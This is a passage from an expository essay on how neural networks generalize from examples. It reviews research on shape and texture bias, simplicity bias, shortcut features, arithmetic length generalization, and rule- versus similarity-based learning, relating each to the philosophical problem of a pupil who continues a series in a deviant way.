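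Converting 1,000 categories into 16 also affects the result. A network's first guess may be "rabbit" and its second "cat", but if "rabbit" is not among the 16 options, the test records "cat". According to Kim and colleagues, when all categories count, convolutional networks name the right shape for an average of 4 per cent of the images and the right texture for 21 per cent. With the restricted list, the averages are 20 and 30 per cent. These averages would give a shape bias of 16 per cent with all categories and 40 per cent with the restricted list, from the same networks and pictures. The choice of objects also matters. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) shows that the balance between shape and texture answers varies widely between categories.

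Kim and colleagues propose a replacement test with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by pattern, such as brain coral. Each picture presents one cue as cleanly as possible. A network scores 1 if the right label is first in its full list of guesses, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. Its texture preference is its average score for patterns divided by the sum of its averages for patterns and shapes. On this measure ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, which is almost balanced, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. Later networks such as CLIP lean towards shape.

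This is a better test of how well a network can use each cue, but not obviously of which cue it follows when the two disagree. A learner may recognise both equally well and still always follow the same one in a conflict, as people seem to do. In the original experiment, people named nearly all of the textures correctly when shown them alone, but still called the elephant-skinned cat a cat. The balanced score therefore doesn't refute the older finding about ResNet-50.

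### Which of these is also a dax?

Tartaglini and colleagues gave networks a version of the children's "dax" test, which has no list of 16 categories to choose from. They used sets of three pictures: an example, a picture with the same shape but a different texture, and a picture with the same texture but a different shape. A network converts each picture into a long list of numbers before producing a label. The researchers compared these lists and counted a shape decision whenever the example's list was closer to the shape match's list than to the texture match's. Every set of three counted towards the score.

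With the original cue-conflict images, ResNet-50's shape bias on this test was 2 per cent. The researchers then faded out the texture in the background, leaving the object with its odd surface on plain white, as in experiments with children. Every network's shape bias rose, ResNet-50's to slightly above 50 per cent. CLIP scored between 70 and 80 per cent, as did a network trained on video from a camera that one child wore between the ages of six and 32 months. Much of the apparent preference for texture had evidently come from the background. People had seen the same crowded backgrounds and still answered by shape, perhaps because of the icons or because they are better at separating an object from its background.

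The preference for shape was weaker when Tartaglini and colleagues used simple new silhouettes with new textures, which is closest to what children see. Some networks went by texture when the objects were large. But when the objects also appeared in different positions, ResNet-50, CLIP and a third network all favoured shape more than untrained networks of the same designs did. They had learned some of this preference in training and applied it to unfamiliar objects.

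The comparison with children is less direct than it looks because the networks are never given a name for the object. Children's preference for shape is also much weaker when they hear no name, so the networks' modest scores may be closer to children's results in that condition than to their results in the naming test.

Tür and colleagues did supply names, and they gave five vision-language models the same 1-to-7 rating task as their adult participants. The models included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and all five are well behind today's strongest. The five models ranked the alterations in the same order as people did, with changes to parts and shape at the top. A change of colour made very little difference to most of them. The rank correlation with human ratings ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of change.

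However, the models' ratings favored keeping the name much more than people's did. After ten rounds of removing parts or deforming the shape, people tended to reject the name, but most of the models still gave it ratings between 4 and 6. Unlike people's ratings, the models' were barely lower for wholly new objects. A model taught the word "dax" would match its teacher on which changes matter, but would also apply the word to many things no teacher had in mind.

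The high ratings may partly reflect a tendency to agree. Tür and colleagues showed one of the models, Qwen2-VL, pairs of completely different objects and asked the same question. Its most common rating was 3, and it gave a 6 in 30 per cent of cases. The model's high ratings are therefore poor evidence of how widely it would use the word elsewhere. The order of the ratings is better evidence, because a tendency to agree would raise all of them alike.

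### Fine detail and hidden shapes

Many networks seem to give more weight than people do to fine detail and small parts, and less to the coarse layout of a whole picture. This claim has held up better than the broader one that networks go by texture and people by shape. The broader claim described only convolutional networks trained in a particular way, and the backgrounds of the test pictures exaggerated the difference.

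The newest comparison supports the narrower claim. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) tested recent open models and a very large group of people online on seven conflicts between visual cues, none of them shape against texture. In one, the coarse light and dark areas come from one picture and the fine detail from another. People went by the coarse areas 79.5 per cent of the time. Two Gemma 4 models did so 42 and 44 per cent of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 56 per cent and InternVL3.5-8B 60 per cent. Some of the difference may come from viewing conditions, since a small or distant picture loses its fine detail.

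Another of their conflicts shows that the four models depend on where the edges are, which counts against the view of networks as texture detectors. A picture can be broken down mathematically into waves of light and dark. The strength of each wave (its amplitude) roughly reflects how much pattern there is at each scale, and its position (its phase) determines where the edges fall. When the amplitude and phase came from different pictures, people answered by phase 97.4 per cent of the time, and the models did so more than 99 per cent of the time.

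Prompting models to look at pictures as people do does not reliably work. Prompts made the models report the left or the right half of a picture almost perfectly, but an instruction to use the coarse areas moved their answers by only 7 to 15 percentage points. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the cues that resisted prompting were hard to recover from the information that the image-processing part of the model passes to the language part, and a prompt cannot make the model use information that has mostly been lost by then.

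A network that matches people on one test of shape against texture may still differ from them on another. Lu and colleagues used scenes whose elements together form a large hidden shape, which people recognise easily. An ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs, the method that had produced a shape bias of 81 per cent, identified it in 14.3 per cent. GPT-4o reached 15.2 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash 21.2, even though the researchers had told them to look for a shape. The network with the infant-to-adult training did best, with 36.2 per cent. The two commercial models have since had several successors, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The result for restyled photographs doesn't date in the same way. That training had corrected the network where it differed from people, as a teacher might correct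 the deviant pupil's numbers above 1000, but the network still differed from them on the next kind of picture.

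## Do networks prefer simple rules, and are they simple by our measure?

Shape and texture are only two cues, and no list of cue tests could cover every way a network might depart from its teacher. A general preference for simple rules would cover many more of them. If networks favoured simple rules as strongly as people do, and the same rules were simple for both, neither networks nor people would ever learn most of the rules that fit a set of examples. There is good evidence that networks favour simple rules. It is harder to show that these rules are simple by our measure, partly because a rule is simple only relative to some measure.

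### Short in which language?

The usual measure of simplicity is description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a list of answers is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the list. A program that prints "yes, no" 64 times only has to contain the pair and the number 64. A list of 128 coin tosses usually has no description much shorter than itself, so its program has to include every toss. No procedure can calculate this length for every list, so researchers use substitutes, such as how much file compression shrinks the list.

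The length also depends on the language. Goodman paired "grue" with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue before the chosen date and green from then on. In English, "grass is grue" needs a longer description that includes the date. But in a language where "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words, "grass is green" needs the longer description, because green things are grue before the date and bleen from then on.

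Changing the programming language can lengthen a description by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This hardly matters for very long lists, but for short ones it can change which of two hypotheses counts as simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any preference can be described as a preference for simplicity, since we can always invent a code that gives the shortest descriptions to whatever the learner favours. So the claim that networks prefer simple rules is informative only if the measure of simplicity is chosen independently of the networks' behaviour.

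We can't measure a network's simplicity by counting its weights, because the simplicity that matters is that of the function it computes, and a huge network can compute a very simple function. In the experiments of *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the data.

### What random weights compute

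Training starts from random weights, so it helps to know what a network tends to compute before it has seen any examples. A single unit with two inputs shows that some functions can be more likely than others even when each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each input is 1 if a lamp is lit and 0 if it is dark. The unit multiplies each input by a random weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. A quarter of the time both weights are positive, and the unit outputs "yes" whenever at least one lamp is lit. Another quarter of the time both are negative, and it always outputs "no". In the remaining cases the signs differ, and the output for two lit lamps depends on which weight is larger in magnitude, which gives four more functions with a probability of one eighth each. The other ten of the 16 possible functions never appear. They include the simple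 function "both are lit", so this unit is too small to show a preference for simplicity.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, made this kind of count for a network with seven yes/no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes/no answer. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸, and the network could compute almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random sets of weights and recorded which function each one produced. Some functions came up again and again, whereas if all had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The frequencies fitted a formula in which the hundredth most common function is a hundredth as common as the most common one. If the formula holds for all the functions,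 the most common one turns up about once in 89 draws and is about 39 orders of magnitude more likely than the rarest. No sample could ever be large enough to check this for the rarest functions.

The common functions were all simple, and their frequencies respected a ceiling:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and K(f) is the approximate description length of its 128 answers. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the ceiling on P(f), so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. The formula comes from a general result about mappings that are themselves easy to describe. It shows what form a bias would take but doesn't prove that a network has one, so the evidence for a bias comes from the counts.

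Valle Pérez and colleagues measured K by compression, but a function's frequency also correlated with the length of its shortest logical formula, which Feldman used to measure how difficult categories are for people. The measures agreed only roughly, because each detects some regularities that the others miss. Still, the correlation is some evidence that networks favour functions that are simple by a measure people devised for other purposes.

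One explanation is that a complex function places more conditions on the weights, so fewer random draws satisfy them all. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports this bias toward simple functions in a perceptron, a network with a single layer. Among functions of seven inputs that answer "yes" to half of the input patterns, the seven most likely each copy one input and ignore the other six.

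### Weakening the preference

Engineers train networks rather than drawing weights at random until the examples fit, and a trained network might generalize well for some reason other than simplicity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this possibility by varying how strongly networks prefer simple functions. In networks built from a certain kind of unit, drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakens this preference. They trained one network with a strong preference and one with a weak preference on 64 of the 128 patterns until neither made any errors, then tested both on the other 64.

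About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 examples, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. It usually learned a function slightly simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network learned a more complex one. The gap in errors shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on the most complex targets.

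The weakly biased network still strongly favored simple functions, and its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and random weights are about equally likely to give a function of any complexity. But if the probability is only 2^(−K/2), functions of length 40 are together about a thousand times as likely as functions of length 20. The same arithmetic applies to deviant generalizations. If a trillion of them fit the examples, and each is a million times less likely than the intended rule, together they are still a million times more likely than it.

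Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern when larger networks learned to label handwritten digits and photographs, though they couldn't calculate the probabilities directly in those cases. They also cite evidence that ordinary training arrives at a given function about as often as that function appears among random draws that fit the examples. For models like GPT-4, they expect biases from the training procedure to matter a great deal too.

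### Slow waves and single flips

The order in which a network learns is one of those biases. We can build any curve by adding up waves, slow ones for its broad outline and fast ones for its detail. Nasim Rahaman and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks trained on a sum of waves learn the slow ones first. So a network that has only partly learned a curve has a smoothed version of it, and it tends to fill the gaps between examples smoothly.

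For yes/no inputs, the closest thing to smoothness is low sensitivity, meaning that changing one input seldom changes the answer. With three lamps, "the first lamp is lit" has a sensitivity of 1, because only switching the first lamp changes the answer. "An odd number of lamps is lit" has a sensitivity of 3, because switching any lamp changes the answer. Satwik Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) compared transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with an older kind that reads its input one step at a time. Transformers tended to compute less sensitive functions than the older networks, both with random weights and after training. When the right answer depended on only a few of many inputs, transformers generalized almost perfectly even if some training labels were wrong, while the older networks fitted the wrong labels too.

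The rule "an odd number of lamps is lit" can be stated in a short sentence but has the highest possible sensitivity, so the two measures of simplicity disagree about it. Human difficulty seems to match sensitivity here, because with three features this rule is Type VI, the hardest of the six kinds of category that students learned. But sensitivity doesn't predict the rest of the order in which people found the categories difficult. Average sensitivity over the eight figures is 2 for Type II and 1.5 for Types III and IV, so a learner guided by sensitivity alone should find Type II harder than the other two, but students found it easier.

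### When the easiest feature is enough

A preference for simple rules can also lead to generalizations that look bizarre to us. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simpler if it can separate the two classes with a boundary made of fewer straight pieces. Their example is telling white swans from bears. A rule that uses only colour is simple and fails only on polar bears, while a rule that uses shape is more complex and almost always works.

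In their main experiment with images, each picture had a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photograph in the bottom half. One class paired a 0 with a car, and the other paired a 1 with a truck. Four well-known image networks learned to separate the classes perfectly. The researchers then shuffled the top halves between pictures, and accuracy fell to chance. When they shuffled the bottom halves instead, neither accuracy nor the networks' confidence changed. The vehicles were not too hard to learn, since a network trained on the bottom halves alone got 95.4 per cent right.

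Shah and colleagues didn't test people on these pictures, but a person would probably notice that the digit and the vehicle always go together, and would hesitate if a 0 later appeared above a truck. We can see and say "car" and "truck" as easily as "nought" and "one" because our visual system and our language already distinguish them. A network that starts from random weights and raw pixels has neither. It can separate a 0 from a 1 with something close to a single straight boundary, but it needs a boundary made of many straight pieces to tell cars from trucks. "Go by the digit" is therefore the simple rule for the network, and a rule that also checks the vehicle is longer without fitting the examples any better. The network generalized just as we would expect if it preferred simple rules, but the rules that are simple for it differ from those that are simple for us.

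Networks can prefer a simple feature even when relying on it makes them less accurate. Shah and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which the simple feature gave the right answer only 95 per cent of the time and the complex features gave it every time. Small networks trained on this dataset relied entirely on the simple feature and got about 95 per cent right, though they reached 100 per cent once the researchers removed that feature. Training several networks and combining their answers didn't solve the problem. The researchers designed their datasets to isolate the effect, so it may be less extreme in ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) object that such demonstrations lack a general definition of a feature. They supply one and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

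Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when a network should give up an easy feature. They compare learning to sending the training labels to someone in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a rule and then pays a little for every example that the rule predicts imperfectly:

total cost = length of the rule + number of examples × bits wasted per example.

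Suppose an easy rule takes 20 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example, while a harder rule takes 120 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit per example. The easy rule uses fewer bits in total until 250 examples, where the totals are equal (20 + 125 = 120 + 25), and after that the harder rule uses fewer.

They tested the idea by training networks to sort handwritten digits into small and large numbers. The colour of a digit was an easy but unreliable cue. Networks trained on few examples went by colour, and those trained on more went by shape. In another version, a strip of dots at the edge of the picture was the most reliable cue, but to use it a network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns. With enough examples, networks switched from shape to the dots. A teacher who went by shape and kept adding examples of the same kind would therefore have made the network's rule less like her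 own. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

If two features both predict perfectly, neither needs extra bits to correct errors, so the simpler one gives the shorter description however many examples there are. That fits the results for the digits and vehicles. It fits the 95 per cent feature less well, because with enough examples the more accurate rule should have saved more bits on errors than it added in length. Perhaps the dataset was too small, or training got stuck on the rule the network learned first.

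Marty and colleagues measure a rule's length by adding up the extra errors a network makes on new examples before it masters the rule, so a rule is simple for a given network if that network learns it quickly. This definition is close to circular, but the predictions aren't, because the researchers measured each feature separately and then predicted which one the network would use when all were available.

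What counts as simple can also change with the task. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner might instead move the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Both rules give the right question for "The dog can swim". *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes earlier networks that learned a rule based on word order from examples like these. Networks trained on the same examples with a more realistic objective learned the rule based on sentence structure. A learner that needs sentence structure for other purposes already has most of the human rule, so the rest takes less description.

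### The same lessons for people and networks

In the first experiment of *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 207 people to sort eight drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, antennae and body pattern. One feature gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions, which makes this a Type V category. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 trials in the same order.

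People and networks both began with the one-feature rule. Among people who saw rule-following bugs and exceptions mixed throughout, nearly half were using the rule alone by the third of five blocks, while a quarter had also learned the exceptions. In the first block, this group got only 44 per cent of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because they were applying the rule to the exceptions. All 63 matching networks also fell below chance on exceptions at some point in the first half of training.

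Other participants saw mostly rule-following bugs first and exceptions later, or the reverse. The table gives the percentage of learners using each strategy in the final test.

| Order of lessons | Rule and exceptions: people | Rule and exceptions: networks | Rule only: people | Rule only: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple first | 65.3 | 51.4 | 22.2 | 19.4 |
| Mixed | 44.4 | 41.3 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
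| Exceptions first | 19.4 | 29.2 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The percentages are similar partly because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to match human accuracy as closely as possible. The direction of the effect is stronger evidence, since teaching the simple cases first helped networks with the exceptions in 34 of the 35 settings the researchers tried. The one real difference was that starting with the simple cases also made people better at the rule-following bugs, but made networks slightly worse at them. That disadvantage disappeared when training ended with a block of mixed examples.

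A second experiment, with 1,027 people, varied what the learners knew beforehand. Some first learned to sort other bugs by a single feature, and the rest by a combination of two. Everyone then did the original task. After the one-feature lesson, teaching simple cases first raised the share of people who mastered the exceptions from 41.7 to 78.8 per cent, compared with a rise from 51.4 to 73.4 per cent after the two-feature lesson. Networks showed the same pattern, possibly because of how their hidden units represented the bugs. The units used effectively one dimension after the one-feature lesson and about three after the two-feature lesson. Training adjusts the weights for a neglected feature only weakly, so it is hard to get a network to use a feature it has learned to ignore.

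This is the best direct evidence that people and networks can share a preference for simplicity. But the researchers gave each network the three features as three numbers, while people saw drawings whose wings, antennae and bodies were easy to tell apart. Both therefore had the same features to work with, and the rule "go by the wings" was equally short for both. In Shah and colleagues' pictures, the network had to find its own features among the pixels, and what was simple for it no longer matched what would seem simple to us. The agreement on the bugs is therefore weak evidence about tasks in which nobody has supplied the features.

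### Is there a bias that suits everything?

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that explaining how general-purpose AI models generalize requires something close to universal induction. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed the ideal version in 1964. His method uses every program that would have produced the data so far, gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), and predicts by a weighted vote. A program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. No computer can carry this out, because no general method can tell which programs will ever produce an answer.

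Ebtekar and colleagues deal with the dependence on language by letting programs use everything the learner already has. For example, to produce the text of *Hamlet*, someone with nothing else needs the whole play written out, someone with an internet connection needs only a short command to download it, and someone who knows it by heart needs only the title. They call this available information the learner's vantage point, and prove that another method can predict much better than universal induction only if its program contains information about the data that the learner's vantage point lacks. They cite the work on random weights as a sign that real networks have a bias of roughly this kind, but acknowledge that we don't yet know whether networks favour all short programs.

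Several philosophers and computer scientists reject the ideal itself, and other researchers think a preference for simplicity suits only some kinds of data. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* accepts Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, as a sensible general policy but argues for distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. Evolution took millions of years to produce vision, so a trivial rule that seems to recognize objects probably relies on a coincidental pattern in the training pictures. Marty and colleagues likewise conclude that simplicity bias neither ensures nor prevents good generalization.

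The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Ebtekar and colleagues promise only that no method the learner could have used would have done much better, so its predictions may still be wrong. A network that sorts digits and vehicles by the digit may be doing the best it can from its vantage point. The promise also covers total errors over a long run of data, so a learner can meet it and still get the next case wrong. Most importantly for teaching, a person and a network have different vantage points, so both could come close to the ideal and still continue the same examples differently. Even a successful theory of universal induction would therefore not show that networks generalize as we do.

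### What the pupil's rule would cost

In ordinary arithmetic, the deviant pupil's rule has to specify 1000, which takes about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If the change of step takes another three bits, his rule is 13 bits longer than "add 2". With weights of 2^(−K), that makes it about 8,000 times less likely. More examples below 1000 don't change this ratio. If the teacher wanted 1004 and 1008, a learner that had given each of these answers a 1 per cent chance would lose about 6.6 bits on each, so two examples would be enough to outweigh the 13 extra bits of the longer rule.

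A learner of this kind is even less likely to adopt the formula that gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 34. The formula needs a new bracket for every example, and its curve turns sharply just beyond the last one, which a bias towards slow waves also makes less likely. So a preference for short descriptions disfavours the deviant rules that philosophers usually invent, which contain an arbitrary date or number, provided the network's basic vocabulary resembles ours at that point. If the pupil's step were the basic operation in that vocabulary, the teacher's rule would be the one that needed the extra 13 bits.

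Other deviant rules are still simple. A network may use an easy feature that happened to go with the right answer in every example, as the digit went with the vehicle. It may also ignore something that never varied. Suppose a network learns "+2" only from numbers below 1000, written with three digits, and then has to continue from 1000. It could ignore the new fourth digit and add 2 to the last three, which gives 002. That rule fits every example the network has seen and needs no exception for a particular number. For a network that works on three columns of digits, it may well be shorter than the teacher's rule, which needs an extra instruction for carrying into a fourth.

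## Do networks follow a rule beyond its examples?

Barman and colleagues tested how well language models add numbers longer than any in the training examples. They took models already trained on text and trained each one further on 50,000 sums, with a limit on the number of digits in each number. Then they tested each model on new sums within the limit and on sums whose numbers were one to four digits longer. An answer counted as right only if every digit was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five of the models, with ordinary training and with three aids.

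| Model and digit limit | Training | Within the limit | 1–2 digits over | 3–4 digits over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 | ordinary | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 small, 6 | column encoding | 99.5 | 58 | 1 |
| SmolLM-135M, 6 | ordinary | 95 | 16 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M, 6 | column encoding | 99 | 59 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 | ordinary | 94 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 | added number signal | 98 | 27 | 0.1 |
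| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 | ordinary | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 | added number signal | 98.5 | 73 | 10 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 | digit positions | 92 | 73 | 34 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 | ordinary | 99 | 14 | 2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 | added number signal | 99 | 34 | 8 |

Within the limit, the models with aids got nearly all the sums right, but GPT-2 with ordinary training got fewer than a third right. Barman and colleagues nonetheless describe all their models as near ceiling within the limit.

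People also make more mistakes on longer sums because there are more columns to get wrong, but their accuracy falls slowly. Someone who gets each column right 99 per cent of the time will get about 86 per cent of 15-digit sums right and about 85 per cent of 16-digit sums. Llama-3.2-1B went from 94 per cent to almost nothing, so it hadn't learned a procedure that works column by column with occasional errors.

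The published scores count right answers but don't describe the wrong ones, so the fall doesn't show that the model had learned some other rule, as the deviant pupil had. If a model dropped the extra digit every time, it would resemble the pupil who writes 1004. If it wrote digits more or less at random, it would be closer to the beginner who can't yet continue the series.

The three aids in the table all helped. The column encoding replaced the written number with one that keeps each digit in its column, the added signal supplied the number's size and digits alongside the unchanged text, and the digit positions marked each digit's column. Although the digit positions contain nothing about carrying, they raised Qwen3-0.6B from 0 to 34 per cent on the longest sums, so much of the difficulty must have been lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues tried three more remedies on an easier question,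 whether every number in a list is positive. They stated the rule in the prompt, trained a network to write down a running verdict after each number, and changed how the network weighs one part of its input against another. The first two helped the models handle longer lists, but accuracy still collapsed when the lists got long enough.

### Stating a rule and following it

Language models can still get long sums wrong when the prompt spells out the rule for addition. Barman and colleagues gave larger models these steps: add the last digit of each number and any carry, write down the resulting digit, delete the last digits, and repeat. They asked for every step as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82 to 0 on the same tests.

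Only 24 of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums came with correct written steps. Across sums of all lengths, it deleted the last digits properly more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but the carry was right in only 49 per cent of steps, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, so its last line would have given 100000, but it gave the correct answer, 96460.

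The model added five-digit numbers by some method other than the one it wrote out. Kripke's test for whether someone means addition is whether their wrong answers look like slips in a procedure we share. The test doesn't seem to cover a model that gets the right answer by a bizarre procedure, which a teacher who saw only the answers would not notice.

In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave ten models word problems, one of them about a woman who gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Each model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c) × d, and then apply it to a new problem, such as a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. Qwen3-32B solved 92 per cent of the new problems directly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B solved 90 per cent. When they had to use the formulas they had written, they solved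 87 and 72 per cent.

The researchers then used quantities of up to 13 digits. Llama-3.1-70B still wrote the right formula more than 85 per cent of the time, but its success rate in applying the formula fell from 59 to 2 per cent. This looks to me more like bad arithmetic than a deviant understanding of the problem. A person without pencil and paper would also know which calculation to do with 13-digit numbers but fail to carry it out.

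All of these models have openly available weights, and the ones in the table are very small by current standards. The researchers also switched off Qwen3's option to reason at length before answering. The results are therefore weak evidence about today's strongest models, which can work through a long sum in writing or run a program to do it. They are better evidence about what training on examples alone produces.

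### By rule or by resemblance

A learner who hasn't found the teacher's rule may still have a way to handle new cases. Psychologists distinguish rule-based generalization, in which the learner judges each new case by one condition, from exemplar-based generalization, in which the learner judges it by its overall similarity to remembered cases. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) designed a test that separates this difference from a preference for one feature over another. A learner gets one of three short lessons in the invented words "dax" and "fep", then names a green circle.

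| Lesson | Examples | A learner using the simplest rule | A learner using overall similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond: dax; purple circle: fep | could say either | could say either |
| Zero shot | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond: dax; purple diamond: fep; purple circle: fep | dax | could say either |

In the cue-conflict lesson, colour and shape predict the names equally well, so the answer shows which feature the learner prefers. The partial-exposure lesson has three examples. Two are diamonds with different names, which rules out shape, while colour fits all three. A learner looking for a rule should therefore call a green circle a "dax". A learner who goes by similarity has reason to give either name, because the green circle shares its colour with a dax and its shape with the third example, a purple circle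 called a "fep". The zero-shot lesson is the same but leaves out the purple circle. If adding that example makes a learner worse at naming the green circle, the learner must be using similarity.

Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to go by shape after the first lesson and to say "dax" after the third. They tried the design on a small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. It had to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and the irrelevant feature was whether a review contained the word "film". When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84 per cent of the test reviews that did. The researchers then included training reviews with the word "film", all with the opposite verdict to the test reviews. Accuracy on the test reviews fell to 30 per cent, even though every label was correct and the rule "go by the verdict" still fitted every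 review.

A network that relied equally on the word and the tone would have scored about 50. This one did worse because a single word is easier to pick up than the tone of a review, and in the cue-conflict version it went by "film" about 80 per cent of the time. The fall to 30 therefore mixes the two biases that the design is supposed to separate. To address this, the researchers trained image networks on six pairs of features in photographs of faces. Even when the two features in a pair were about equally easy to learn, the networks tended to rely on similarity. One network trained to tell men from women recognised 75 per cent of blond men as men when its training set included no blond women, and 60 per cent when it included some.

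Correct examples had made these networks worse at following the rule. Wittgenstein's teacher could at least assume that more examples would do no harm.

Whether a network followed the rule turned out to depend on where the examples were. Training puts examples into a network's weights, but a user can also put a few into the prompt and ask the model to continue, with no change to the weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave partial-exposure lessons in both ways to transformers that had learned nothing else. The transformers followed the rule completely when the lesson was in the weights, but when it was in the prompt they went by similarity and chose the two names equally often.

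The result for the weights contradicts the earlier one. The networks were of a different kind, but the difference in materials may matter more. Chan and colleagues gave their transformers each item as two separate blocks of 32 numbers, one for each feature. The features were already separated, as they were in the bugs that people and small networks learned to sort. A feature is easier to ignore when it has its own block than when it is spread over the pixels of a face.

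Chan and colleagues also tested language models, using colour words and shape words in the prompt. A model with 70 billion weights partly followed the rule, while one with a billion went by similarity. The language models preferred colour to shape, the reverse of what children do with new names. The researchers suggest that ordinary language is full of rule-like patterns and that only large models learn them. In support, they showed that a small transformer also followed rules in the prompt after training on sequences that required rule-following. A network does not always need new cases to resemble old ones. According to *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021), convolutional networks that had learned to tell the pattern ABA from ABB could also do so in new words.

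Two learners can both find rules but differ in which ones they find easily. Qiu and Leong taught the same invented categories to the 24 children and to an image network, ResNet-18. The children saw six pairs of pictures for six seconds each, and the network went through its pictures 200 times. In some lessons the paired examples differed only in the feature that mattered, and in others they also differed in irrelevant ways. The table gives the percentage correct when all the examples had labels.

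| Examples | Category defined by | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely matched | size | 100 | 90 |
| Closely matched | shape | 96 | 80 |
| Closely matched | pattern | 100 | 90 |
| Poorly matched | size | 48 | 100 |
| Poorly matched | shape | 90 | 60 |
| Poorly matched | pattern | 82 | 93 |

Both columns average about 86 per cent, though the children's score counts how many of the six members they picked out, while the network's counts all the pictures. The network scored highest on size and lowest on shape. Children had the most trouble with size. With closely matched examples, they needed only one label out of six to get every shape category right, where the network scored 53 per cent. The children's difficulty with size is arguably a sign of good sense, since very few nouns apply to things just because they are large.

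### Learning an invented language

Rules become more useful when a learner can combine them. Someone who knows what "twice" means and learns a new verb can perform the action twice without more teaching. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that the recurrent networks of the time were bad at this, even after learning thousands of commands built from the same words.

People are good at following a rule beyond its examples, but they bring habits of their own. Lake, Tal Linzen and Baroni tested three of these in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (2019), where people responded to made-up words with sequences of coloured symbols. People tend to give each word exactly one symbol. They also assume that two words don't share a symbol, which is the mutual exclusivity bias that children show with names. And they put the symbols in the same order as the words, which the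 researchers call iconic concatenation. About 94 per cent of responses kept to the order of the words, although no example had shown how to combine them. In some trials every symbol already belonged to a word, so people had to break either the first habit or the second. They split evenly, so people given the same examples went on in different ways.

In a later version of the task, people studied 14 instructions in an invented language. "Dax" meant a red circle, "zup" meant a yellow one, and "blicket" meant putting the first item on both sides of the second, so "dax blicket zup" was red, yellow, red. They then had to carry out ten new instructions, some more complex than any they had studied. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, report that 80.7 per cent of the answers from 23 people followed the intended rules.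 Many of the other answers followed the same habits as before. For example, one word reversed the order of the items on either side of it, but people often kept the original order.

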